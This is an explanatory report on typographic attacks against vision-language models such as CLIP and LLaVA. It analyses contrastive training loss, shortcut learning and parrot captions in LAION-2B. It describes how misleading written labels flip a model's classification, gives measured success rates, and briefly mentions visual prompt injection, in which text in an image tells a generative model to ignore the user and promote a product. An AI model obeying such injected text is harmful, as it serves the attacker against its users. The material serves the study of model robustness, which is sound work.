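# How training data affects whether vision-language models are misled by text in images

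## What a typographic attack is and how the models it fools are trained

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together and can then relate the two, for example by picking the caption that fits a photograph or answering a question about it. Many such models also respond to writing inside a picture, such as on a shop sign or a T-shirt, and connect it with what the word means. A typographic attack exploits this ability by putting readable, misleading text into an image, so that the model's answer follows the text instead of the object. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026), a collection of photographs for testing such attacks, gives the example of a clock with the word "taxi" next to it, which a model may classify as a taxi.

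The attack requires no programming or access to the model's internals. OpenAI, whose researchers named it in 2021, said that pen and paper are enough. A leading explanation for why it works is the training data. Many images on the web contain text that their captions repeat, so a model can often match an image to its caption just by reading. Whether this explanation is right depends on how the models learn and what goes wrong when a label misleads them.

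### Learning by matching pictures to captions

Most of the research concerns contrastive models, especially CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues describe how they made it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together. The vision encoder turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length.

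Training uses batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. The training program compares every image in a batch with every caption, making over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are genuine pairs. A loss function penalises the two encoders when a genuine pair has dissimilar vectors or a mismatched pair has similar ones, and the program adjusts both encoders to reduce the penalty. Over many batches, the vectors of matching images and captions move closer together, while those of mismatched ones move apart.

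"Similar" here refers to cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors don't affect it.

The procedure does not specify which image features the vision encoder should pick up. Any feature that helps separate the right caption from 32,767 wrong ones will lower the penalty, and lettering can do that as well as fur or wheels can. OpenAI's engineers built no reading module into CLIP, but Radford and colleagues list optical character recognition (reading text in images) among the tasks it learned during training.

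### From similarity to a label

A trained contrastive model can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting pictures into categories for which it never received labelled examples. The user writes the candidate categories as short texts, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". The text encoder turns each text into a vector, the vision encoder does the same for the picture, and the model picks the category whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's.

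To get probabilities, the program divides each similarity by a small number, the temperature, and applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each result and rescales the values to sum to one. CLIP learns its temperature during training. Radford and colleagues kept it from falling below 0.01, which is equivalent to multiplying the similarities by at most 100.

In an invented example, a photograph of an apple has a similarity of 0.28 to "apple" and 0.20 to "iPod". Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 turns these into 28 and 20. The difference is 8, and *e*⁸ is about 2,981, so the model gives "apple" odds of roughly 2,981 to 1, or a probability of 99.97%. Someone then sticks a note with the word "iPod" on the apple. The similarity to "apple" falls to 0.25 and the similarity to "iPod" rises to 0.31. The difference is now 6 in favor of "iPod", and *e*⁶ is about 403, so the model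 gives "iPod" a probability of 99.75%.

The similarities moved by only 0.03 and 0.11. The temperature turns these modest shifts into a switch from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in another, so it is easy to read too much into a fooled model's confidence. In the example, the picture's vector is still fairly close to "apple", but the classifier's output can't show this because its list of answers has no entry for an apple with a note on it.

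The similarity that a trained CLIP model computes between an image and a caption, known as the CLIP score, is also used to filter training data. People who assemble training data often keep only the pairs that score above some threshold, assuming that a low score means the caption has little to do with the image. But the score partly reflects whether text in the image matches the caption. With the invented numbers above and a threshold of 0.30, the filter would keep the labelled apple with the caption "iPod" (0.31) and throw away the plain apple with the caption "apple" (0.28).

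### The apple and the iPod

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) published the first demonstration in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, two months after CLIP came out. They mainly studied what made individual neurons in the vision encoder respond. A neuron is a single unit whose output rises for some inputs and not for others. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man, and to an image of the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". For comparison, they show a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to faces but not significantly to text.

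All these neurons are in CLIP's vision encoder, and the text encoder, which handles captions, has no part in their responses. Near the end of the vision encoder, a picture of a thing and a picture of its name therefore already produce some of the same signals, which makes the two harder to distinguish in later stages. This overlap suggested the attack, so the team put wrong labels on several household objects and recorded how the classification changed.

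The apple with the "iPod" note became the famous case. According to Gizmodo, the model was more confident about the labelled apple than about the bare one. It had given the bare apple a 0.4% chance of being an iPod, according to a reader's comment under Boing Boing's *OpenAI discovers its visual AI can be fooled by written notes*. The article itself gives figures for other pictures. For a photograph of a chihuahua, the model's top answer was "Chihuahua" at 17.5%, ahead of several similar breeds. With the word "pizza" printed over the photograph eight times, the model gave pizza 83.7% and Chihuahua 1.5%. For a meerkat under eight copies of "iPod", it gave iPod 95.5% and meerkat 0.2%.

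To measure how often the attack works, Goh and colleagues automated it. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, printed a chosen text at the same eight places on each, and counted how often the target category became the classifier's top answer. Before the attack, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the images.

| Text on the image | Target category | Share of attacks that succeeded |
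|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The team chose these texts by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular strings and by searching the category names for short ones that worked well. An arbitrary word would presumably have a lower success rate. "Meow" and "$$$" in the table are not category names, so the encoder does more than match letters. It links the text to a subject, and the subject to a class. The measurements used linear probes, simple classifiers that work directly on the vision encoder's output, so the attack succeeded without the text encoder. The reading therefore happens in the vision encoder, the part of CLIP that other systems reuse.

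### Reading, relying and being fooled

Reading text in an image can also help a model classify it, which suggests that the ability to read is not itself the flaw. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Fort tested CLIP on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. CLIP classified 87.37% of them correctly. When he pasted a handwritten sticker with the name of the true category onto each picture, accuracy rose to 100%. CLIP was using the same ability that leads it to mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod, but here the labels were true.

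This report distinguishes three properties. Reading ability is whether the model can identify a word from an image of it. One can test this with no object present, by showing a contrastive model a picture of a word and checking whether it matches the picture to that word (text spotting). Text reliance is how far the model's answer follows the text when the text and the object conflict. Susceptibility is whether following the text makes the answer wrong.

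A model can rely on text in an image and still classify the image correctly. If the note in the invented example were small and raised the similarity to "iPod" only to 0.24, against 0.25 for "apple", the probability of "apple" would drop from 99.97% to about 73%, but the answer would still be correct. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, observed this with a photograph of a Model T Ford. A small overlay of the word "bike" made CLIP less certain but didn't change its top answer, whereas larger overlays of "mountain bike" and "oxcart" changed the top answer to match the text. They tested individual pictures made for the purpose, so their results show that the size of the text can matter, but not how much it matters in general.

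Typographic attacks don't fool a model that cannot read, but that inability should not be counted as robustness. Noever and Noever tested ResNeXt, an image-only network, alongside CLIP. When shown decorated lettering, ResNeXt picked out shapes in the letters and predicted "sunglass" and "loupe" with low confidence. If a model trained on altered data resists the attack, it may have learned to weigh the text properly or lost the ability to read it. Its accuracy under attack could be the same in both cases.

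The more interesting case is a model that reads well and still answers correctly. People can mostly do this in the Stroop test, where they name the ink color of a word such as "green" printed in red, although they are slower and make more mistakes than usual. CLIP had a very high error rate when Goh and colleagues gave it the same kind of stimulus.

### Models that answer in sentences

A generative vision-language model is a language model that receives images through a vision encoder and replies in text. Its builders often take an existing encoder, feed its output vectors to the language model as additional input, and train the combination on tasks that involve images. The LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested all use a vision encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions, so they also rely on whatever that encoder learned about text.

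However, the language model on top has had its own training and can give the writing more or less weight. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models generally scored better on reading tests and were also less susceptible to misleading labels, so a model that reads better is not necessarily easier to mislead with text.

Generative models are also open to visual prompt injection, in which text in an image contains an instruction, for instance to ignore the user's question and recommend a certain product. The note on the apple, by contrast, gives the object a false name. Westerhoff and colleagues count visual prompt injection among typographic attacks, and both do depend on the model reading the text. But a contrastive model only computes similarities, so it cannot carry out an instruction, while a generative model that follows one may have recognised the apple perfectly well.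 Captions that repeat visible text might explain why the word "iPod" makes a model more likely to match an image with iPods. They much less obviously explain why a model follows instructions in an image, which presumably owes more to the language model's training in following instructions. In the narrow sense, "typographic attack" means only text that gives an object a false name.

### Counting the errors

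Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on images without misleading text, and attacked accuracy is the share on the same images with it. The gap between them measures susceptibility, but interpreting it requires both numbers. For example, a model that falls from 55% to 50% has a small gap mainly because it recognised so little in the clean images.

The two sets of images should differ only in the text. Westerhoff and colleagues took 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and made the clean versions by painting over the writing in the colour of the note. The note hides the same part of the scene in both versions, so it cannot account for a drop in accuracy. A contrastive model uses cosine similarity to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. A generative model gets the same choice as a question with options (a) and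 (b).

When a contrastive model has only two options, the object and the word, every wrong answer is a choice of the word. Random guessing would score about 50%, as would a model that chose each option equally often. Random confusion therefore cannot explain a score below 50%, which shows that the model is using information from the picture to pick the wrong answer. The CLIP encoder inside LLaVA, tested on its own, scored 99.22% on the clean pictures and 33.85% on the attacked ones, so it chose the word in about two out of three attacked pictures.

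Percentages from the two-way test can't be compared with those from the ImageNet test of Goh and colleagues. The two-way choice is easy when the picture has no added text, because the model only has to tell, for example, a clock from a taxi. It is much harder under attack, because the misleading word is always one of the options. The ImageNet test offered a thousand categories and counted successful attacks instead of correct answers. If the added text made a model label a chihuahua as something other than a chihuahua or the object named in the text, the attack would count as a failure even though the answer was wrong.

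## Why captions that repeat visible text could teach a model to rely on reading

If a word appears in both an image and its caption, a model can lower its contrastive training loss by reading the word. Recognising the object then lowers the loss by a smaller amount, which can be calculated from the loss formula.

### What reading does to the loss

For image *i* in a batch of *N* image-caption pairs, the contrastive loss is

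$$L_i = -\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, $s_{ii}$ is the similarity between image *i* and its own caption, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The fraction is the softmax probability $p_i$ that the model assigns to the correct caption among all *N*. Its negative natural logarithm is zero when $p_i = 1$ and grows as $p_i$ shrinks. The training program averages this value over all images, repeats the calculation for matching each caption to one of the *N* images, and takes the mean of the two averages.

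Training adjusts the encoders more strongly where a small change in similarity would lower the loss more. For the right caption, the loss falls at a rate of $(1-p_i)/\tau$ as similarity rises. The division by $\tau$, which *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) also notes for a related loss, affects all pairs alike. The error signal $1-p_i$, the probability that the model still gives to wrong captions, differs between pairs and measures how much each pair can still change the encoders.

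*CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports a final batch size of 32,768 and a final temperature of 0.01 for two of OpenAI's CLIP models. With these values, for example, an encoder with no useful cue gives every caption the same similarity, so the right caption has a probability of 1 in 32,768 and the loss is ln 32,768, or about 10.4.

Now suppose the encoder learns to read, and the word in the image raises the right caption's score 0.13 above every other caption's. Dividing by the temperature turns 0.13 into 13, and *e*¹³ is about 442,000, so the right caption outweighs the 32,767 others combined. Its probability is 93%, the loss is about 0.07, and the error signal drops from almost 100% to about 7%. If the encoder has not yet learned to recognise the object, this pair now pushes it to do so about a fourteenth as hard as before.

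The outcome changes if the word fits several captions or the wrong one:

| Effect of the visible word | Loss | Error signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | almost 100% |
| Puts the right caption 0.13 above all others | 0.07 | 7% |
| Puts ten captions, including the right one, 0.13 above the rest | 2.3 | 90% |
| Puts one wrong caption 0.13 above all others | 13.1 | almost 100% |

A common word such as "sale" might fit ten captions in the batch. Reading it narrows the choice from 32,768 captions to ten, but most of the error signal remains, and the encoder needs something else, such as the object or more of the text, to tell the ten apart. Reading therefore reduces the error signal most when the text is specific, like a book title or shop name.

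The last row could describe a photograph of a clock that contains the word "taxi", in a batch where the clock's caption doesn't mention the word but another image's caption does. Following the text gives a higher loss than having no cue, and the error signal is about fourteen times that of a pair the model already matches by reading. A fairly small number of such pairs could therefore make the model much less likely to follow text.

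These figures depend on the low temperature. At a temperature of 0.07, the same margin of 0.13 would leave the loss at about 8.5, and training would still push the model strongly to learn more. CLIP adjusts its temperature during training, so a slight advantage from reading could matter much more late in training than early on.

If recognising the object instead put the right caption 0.13 above the rest, there would be just as little pressure left to learn to read. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves more generally that, for any single feature, one encoder can ignore it and another can separate images by it, with both reaching the lowest possible contrastive loss. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine which features a model uses. That must also depend on which features it learns more easily.

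*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, a CLIP-type model trained to classify each image-caption combination separately as a match or a mismatch, instead of comparing captions with one another in a softmax. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, notes that SigLIP is still vulnerable, so the problem does not seem to come from the softmax comparison. Under SigLIP's loss too, a pair that the model already matches correctly by reading produces little penalty.

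### Useful cues and easy cues

Machine-learning researchers call this problem shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those in the real world. Reading the text in an image to find its caption would be a shortcut if it worked on most web images but failed on an apple with the wrong label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut relative to another feature, and a model's wrong reliance on the shortcut shows in examples where the two features conflict, as the text and the object do in a typographic attack.

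In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that could explain why a model prefers one feature to another. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer in the training data, and availability is how easily the model can extract the feature from the input. To vary them independently, they generated data with two classes and two features. The "core" feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature was no more reliable, but they made it more available by amplifying its signal. They then compared how much a trained network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier would.

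When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. With enough amplification, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. CLIP's encoders are deep nonlinear networks, so one would expect them to have this bias.

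Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for the trade-off in a simplified two-layer network. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the amplification and *μ* is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04, so the less reliable feature dominates once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the other. This threshold is rough because the derivation uses several approximations, but it suggests that a small advantage in reliability does little to stop the network from relying on the other feature.

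The bias also appeared with images. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colors indicated the class. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, an image classifier relied too much on the circle, even if its color was the less reliable clue. Another experiment used classifiers trained on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the right class 99% of the time, yet the classifiers relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Enlarging the bird or removing parts of the background made them rely more on the bird.

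For text in images, predictivity depends on how often the text indicates the right caption, which researchers can estimate by examining a dataset. Availability is harder to judge. Lettering often covers less of an image than the object does, and reading requires combining strokes into letters and letters into words, so reading might be difficult to learn. But a printed word varies much less in appearance from one image to the next than a dog does, and the text encoder receives the same word in the caption. Hermann and colleagues didn't compare printed words with objects, so we can't tell from their results which is more available to a model like CLIP.

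*Sometimes less is more* (2026), which uses these definitions, notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity, and that researchers don't agree on what makes a feature "simple". *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the right answer, so availability and predictivity are not fully independent in practice. If the same holds for text in images, captions that repeat that text more often would make reading both more useful and easier to learn.

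### Experiments with planted cues

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested what happens when an easy cue competes with the content of a picture. They used SimCLR, a contrastive method that doesn't use captions. It makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it and distorting its colors and trains an encoder to give both copies similar vectors.

In their first test, they overlaid an image of a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph, repeating it in nine fixed places. They did this before SimCLR made its two altered copies of the photograph, so the digit could help match the copies. They varied the number of different digit images, because a larger variety makes each one better at identifying its photograph. After training, they fitted a simple classifier to the encoder's output to see what information it contained. As the variety increased,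 the encoder became better at distinguishing digits and much worse at distinguishing objects. The digits had little effect on a network trained with ImageNet's category labels, presumably because they didn't help predict the category.

Another test used images of two digits on a blank canvas. When both digits measured 20 by 20 pixels, a classifier using SimCLR's output identified them 98.7% of the time. When the second digit measured 80 by 80, accuracy was 99.4% on the large digit but fell to 20.3% on the small one, close to the 16.5% for an untrained network. With category labels used in training, accuracy on the small digit was 99.0%. Lowering SimCLR's temperature raised accuracy on the small digit only to 39.9%.

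The third test measured how much identifying information it takes to make an encoder ignore a picture. Chen and colleagues attached a random number to each image as extra channels alongside red, green and blue, using the same number in both copies of the image. With fewer than 15 bits, the encoder completely ignored the colors of pictures from CIFAR-10. Fifteen bits can number 32,768 items, the size of a CLIP batch, so a small identifier can solve the whole matching task. Other contrastive losses and batch sizes gave similar results. A variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns by reconstructing its input, was affected much less.

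*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) shows the same effect during training. SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero when each CIFAR-10 picture had a unique watermark in its corner, but fell much more slowly without the watermarks.

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added captions, which none of these experiments had. Their planted cue was a unique six-digit number for each photograph, which they printed across the top in handwritten digits and repeated at the end of its captions. A photograph of a baseball player, for example, had "1 0 1 9 9 2" in both places. The program picked new handwriting samples each time so that the encoder couldn't memorise one image of each digit.

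They trained two models on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. One was OpenAI's pretrained CLIP model, which they trained further. The other was VSE++, a smaller model that they trained from scratch with the same contrastive loss. They then tested how well the models found the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score, out of 600, is the sum of six percentages: how often the right item came first, in the top five and in the top ten, in each direction.

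| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers, tested without them |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 |

When the test images and captions also carried matching numbers, the models trained with numbers scored perfectly. Without the numbers, VSE++ did about as well as random guessing, because it had learned to match numbers and almost nothing about the photographs. CLIP had already learned a lot about objects, but without the numbers it scored lower than it had before the extra training, so training with the numbers also weakened its existing abilities.

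The team tested whether the digits lowered scores just by being present. When numbers appeared only in the images or only in the captions, they couldn't help with matching, and CLIP's scores did not drop. VSE++'s scores dropped slightly, and only when the numbers were in the captions. The team also varied how many different numbers they used. Giving every pair the same number had no effect on CLIP, but scores fell further as the numbers became more distinctive. Repeated text therefore displaces other learning to the extent that it helps identify the right caption.

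How far the models relied on the cue depended on the training objective as well as the data, since changing the objective reduced the damage while the data stayed the same. One method adds a second task, reconstructing the caption's meaning from its vector. It raised VSE++'s score on Flickr30k from 3.4 to 274.6. Another method adjusts the similarities during training so that the features currently in use become less effective. It raised CLIP's score on Flickr30k from 436.7 in a separate set of runs to 495.2, but left VSE++ near zero. None of these scores reached the level of training without numbers.

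### Why web images may have a weaker effect

CLIP learned to recognise objects, even if it also learned to read. The CLIP encoder inside LLaVA made almost no mistakes when Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs contained no misleading text. Bleeker and colleagues tested their models with matching numbers or with none, but never with a wrong number, so their results show that a cue can suppress other learning, but not that a false cue overrides an object the model can recognise.

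One likely reason for the difference is that only some web images contain text that their captions repeat. Suppose, for example, that 30% of pairs do, and that reading reduces the error signal of each to 7%. The other 70% still have an error signal of almost 100%, so they account for about 97% of the total. These pairs strongly push the encoder to learn about objects, and once it can recognise an apple without text, it can presumably recognise one with text too. In the planted-number experiments, every pair had a number, even when several pairs shared one, so no part of the data forced the models to use the rest of the image.

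This weakens the suppression argument, but a model could still learn both to read and to recognize objects without learning which to follow when they disagree. If a photograph shows an apple and the word "apple", and the caption mentions an apple, both the word and the fruit can raise the similarity between image and caption. Giving the word too much weight does no harm on that pair. It causes problems only when the word is wrong, so the model needs to see such cases to learn a better balance. This account fits CLIP's behavior better than complete suppression does, because it explains how a model can do so well on clean images and still choose the wrong label when text is misleading.

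Planted identifiers are also much cleaner than text in images from the web. Every number was unique, legible, in the same place, and repeated in full in the caption. Real text may be blurred or incomplete, and a caption may repeat only one word of it. Real text is also often accurate about the object, as with the name on a bottle of lemonade. A good classifier should give such text some weight, so reliance on it is only a shortcut if it goes beyond what the evidence justifies. The planted numbers had no connection with the scene, so they don't show how much reliance is justified.

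*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio models, notes that earlier work demonstrated feature suppression by manipulating the inputs. Similar problems seem to occur in more ordinary data. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) identifies the summary sentence at the start of long image captions as a shortcut, and tries to reduce its influence by dropping that sentence or sampling from the others during training. However, this shortcut is in the caption and doesn't involve reading text in images.

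A model might also start relying on reading only after it has learned to recognise objects. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) analyses medical scans, where many reports may fit the same image because they describe the same finding. Once the model has learned to recognise the findings, the loss can fall further only if the model uses details that single out the exact report. The paper lists text in the image among these details, along with border markers and medical devices. It uses this to explain why a model can get worse at zero-shot classification while its training loss keeps falling.

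Web images could work the same way. Recognising a dog might narrow the choice to several hundred captions, and reading the name on its collar could then identify the right one. On this account, good object recognition doesn't protect against text reliance, because it can't separate captions that describe the same kind of object. Text reliance should also grow later than it would if reading were an easy early shortcut, in which case it should appear before the model recognises objects well.

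### Four hypotheses about the data

A dataset with many captions that repeat visible text, known as parrot captions, necessarily has many images with text. It may also contain few pairs in which the text is misleading, and models trained on it may read better. Four hypotheses about what causes susceptibility therefore have to be kept apart:

| Hypothesis | What matters in the training data | Prediction |
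|---|---|---|
| Text share | How many images contain text | Removing images with text lowers susceptibility, even if their captions don't repeat it |
| Repetition | How many captions repeat the text | With the same number of images containing text, fewer parrot captions lower susceptibility |
| Missing conflicts | How few pairs have text that disagrees with the caption | Adding such pairs lowers susceptibility, even if the model reads as well as before |
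| Reading ability | Only how well the data teaches the model to read | Models that read equally well are equally susceptible, whatever their data |

The training loss gives the least support to the hypothesis that models come to rely on reading because many training images contain text. It gives the encoder no direct reason to read text that is unrelated to the caption. Text in images could still have some effect where the caption paraphrases it, as when a poster has the word "sale" and its caption mentions discounts. The planted-number experiments favor caption repetition as the explanation, since numbers that appeared only in the images did no harm.

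The effects of repetition and missing conflicts are difficult to separate. Suppose researchers rewrite the caption of a labelled bottle so that it describes the bottle but omits the brand name. This removes one parrot caption, but it also adds an image whose text does not help find its caption and could lead to a wrong one. Lower susceptibility after such a change would fit both hypotheses. Deleting the image and its caption would remove the repetition without adding a possible conflict. Adding images with deliberately false labels and correct captions would create conflicts while leaving the existing parrot captions in place.

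To test whether reading ability alone explains how often models follow misleading text, researchers need to measure separately how well each model reads, for example with a text-spotting task. If a model trained on altered data reads as well as one trained on the original data but follows misleading text less often, something besides reading ability must also matter.

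## How much text web images contain and how often captions repeat it

The most thorough count covers LAION-2B, a public dataset of about two billion English image-caption pairs that the non-profit LAION collected from the web. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text detector over the images and compared the words it found with the captions. More than half of the images contained text, and a third of the captions shared at least one word with the text in their image.

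### How to count a repeated word

The detector, DeepSolo, outlines each piece of text in an image and outputs the characters it recognises. A program then splits the detected text and the caption into words, drops duplicates and finds the words they share. The co-embedded text rate (CoTR) is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the caption.

For example, a photograph might have the caption "a jar of lemon curd on a kitchen table" and show a jar labelled "lemon curd 300g". The caption has eight distinct words, because "a" occurs twice. Two of them are on the label, so the CoTR is 2/8, or 25%. The "300g" doesn't affect the result because the formula only includes words from the caption.

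A caption counts as a parrot caption if its CoTR is above zero. Lin and colleagues' published pseudocode doesn't skip common words, so a film poster and its caption could match just because both contain "the". CoTR can also come out too low. If DeepSolo misreads "curd" as "card", the CoTR of the invented caption drops to 12.5%.

The exact rate probably misses some true matches because of misreadings, so the team also calculated a fuzzy rate using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. "Card" and "curd" are one change apart, so fuzzy matching can still find the match when "card" is misread as "curd". But it could also match "curd" in a caption with a label that really does read "card", so the fuzzy rate probably includes some false matches.

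### What LAION-2B contains

| LAION-2B | Number or rate |
|---|---|
| Images | 1.985 billion |
| Images with embedded text | 1.084 billion (54.6%) |
| Images that share at least one word with their caption | 663.6 million (33.4% of all, 61.2% of those with text) |
| CoTR, exact matching | 15.4% (28.2% for images with text) |
| CoTR, fuzzy matching | 30.5% (55.8% for images with text) |

The two exact rates are consistent if the 15.4% is an average over captions that counts every image without text as zero, because 28.24% times 54.6% is 15.42%. In such an average, a five-word caption counts as much as a fifty-word one. Dividing 15.4% by the 33.4% of captions that share a word with their image gives 46%, so the average parrot caption has almost half of its distinct words in the image. Lin and colleagues found that many captions share only a few words with the image, but a large number repeat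 its text almost completely.

The introduction of the 2023 preprint gives a much higher figure, with over 90% of captions sharing at least one word with the text in the image. This figure is best treated as a mistake, because the preprint's own table gives 61% for images with text and 33% for all images, and the version published at ECCV 2024 has "over 60%" instead.

A smaller count by hand gives a similar picture. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by what the caption matched:

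| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The depicted scene; the image has no text | 46.7% |
| The depicted scene; the image also has unrelated text | 9.8% |
| Both the depicted scene and the text | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

The text matched the caption in about 40% of the 500 pairs, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. This is somewhat above the 33% from exact matching, possibly because a person can recognise blurred words and paraphrases that the program misses. Maini and colleagues applied a rule from earlier research that removes pairs whose caption and recognised text share five consecutive characters, and it removed only 13.6% of LAION pairs. They note that even the best text recognition misses some of the text in web images.

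The hand count also separates two kinds of parrot caption that word matching counts together. In about half of the pairs with matching text, the text was the only link between image and caption, as with many book covers. Those pairs resemble the planted numbers of Bleeker and colleagues, because recognising objects doesn't help to match the image to its caption. In the other half, the encoder could use either the text or the scene to make the match.

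Neither count measures how often text in an image contradicts the caption. In LAION-2B, about 420 million images, or 21%, contain text that shares no exact word with the caption. Some of these captions presumably paraphrase the text, and DeepSolo may have misread the text in other images. Maini and colleagues classified 9.8% of their pairs as having unrelated text, such as website names. A website name on a photograph of a dog can train the encoder to ignore that name, but it doesn't identify the dog as something else. Pairs that resemble a typographic attack, with a false object name in the image and the true one in the caption, may therefore be much rarer than 9.8%.

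### Two datasets built differently

Lin and colleagues applied the same procedure to two other collections. Conceptual 12M (CC12M) contains web images and captions that its makers selected with fixed rules and without a CLIP model. Multimodal C4 (MMC4) consists of longer web texts with images placed among the sentences, and its makers used CLIP to match images to passages.

| Dataset | Images | With embedded text | CoTR, exact | CoTR, fuzzy |
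|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 1,985 million | 54.6% | 15.4% | 30.5% |
| MMC4 | 527 million | 50.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| CC12M | 9.2 million | 37.1% | 6.2% | 16.8% |

MMC4 has nearly as many images with text as LAION-2B, but a much lower CoTR. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its longer captions. If the invented caption about lemon curd had 40 distinct words instead of eight, the same two shared words would give a CoTR of 5% instead of 25%. So the low rate doesn't mean that MMC4's texts rarely repeat words from the images. The MMC4 figures are also inconsistent. The CoTR for images with text is 15.7%, and half of that would be about 7.9%, not 2.9%, so at least one of the two rates must have been calculated on a different basis.

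CC12M makes a better comparison because it also pairs each image with a caption. Its images contain text less often, and even among images with text the CoTR is only 15.9%, compared with 28.2% in LAION-2B. CC12M's lack of a CLIP filter could explain this, but the rules for building the two datasets also differed in other ways.

### How a score threshold selects repeated text

*LAION-5B* (2022), the paper on the larger collection that includes LAION-2B, describes the filter. The team took images from Common Crawl, a public web archive, along with their alt text, the description that a web page supplies for an image. They calculated each pair's CLIP score with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model and deleted English pairs that scored below 0.28. In a test by Maini and colleagues, LAION's rules, which also exclude non-English captions, kept 13 million of 128 million web pairs.

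A filter this strict can greatly change the mix of images even if it only moderately favors one kind. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 pairs have parrot captions, and that the filter keeps 20% of those and 8% of the rest. It then keeps 30 pairs with parrot captions and 68 without, so the share with parrot captions rises from 15% to 31%.

To find out how much the score depends on text, Lin and colleagues removed the text from LAION images by inpainting, which fills in an area based on the pixels around it. Removing text also removes part of the picture, so they made control versions by inpainting areas shaped like the text in other images. They then scored all versions against the same captions, using the model that LAION had used.

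| Image | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No embedded text | 0.322 |
| With embedded text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text removed | 0.297 |
| Random areas removed instead | 0.326 |
| Only words shared with the caption removed | 0.299 |
| Random areas of this kind removed instead | 0.334 |

Removing all text lowered the mean score by 0.038, while removing random areas lowered it by only 0.010, so most of the drop comes from losing the text itself. Removing only the words that also appear in the caption had almost as large an effect as removing all the text, which suggests that the score depends mainly on repetition. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, a drop of 0.038 in the right caption's score would cut its odds against a rival with an unchanged score by a factor of about 47.

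The effect of text varied a lot between images. Some, such as a picture of a bag with the name "EMILY" on it, scored higher without their text, which had been a distraction. The mean score without text was still above LAION's threshold of 0.28, so we can't tell from the averages how many pairs passed the filter only because of their text. Every pair in the test had already passed, so the sample underrepresents pairs whose text lowered their score, and the effect of text on unfiltered web data could be smaller.

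Raising the threshold would probably make the bias worse. Lin and colleagues grouped pairs by how much the score changed when they removed the text from the image. The mean original score was 0.319 for pairs whose score rose and 0.376 for pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3. This difference is partly automatic, because only a fairly high score can fall that far, but a filter uses the total score whatever its source. The team also found many captions that closely repeated the text in the image, such as "Everton Mints 150g Jar", among the top 5% of scores in LAION-2B.

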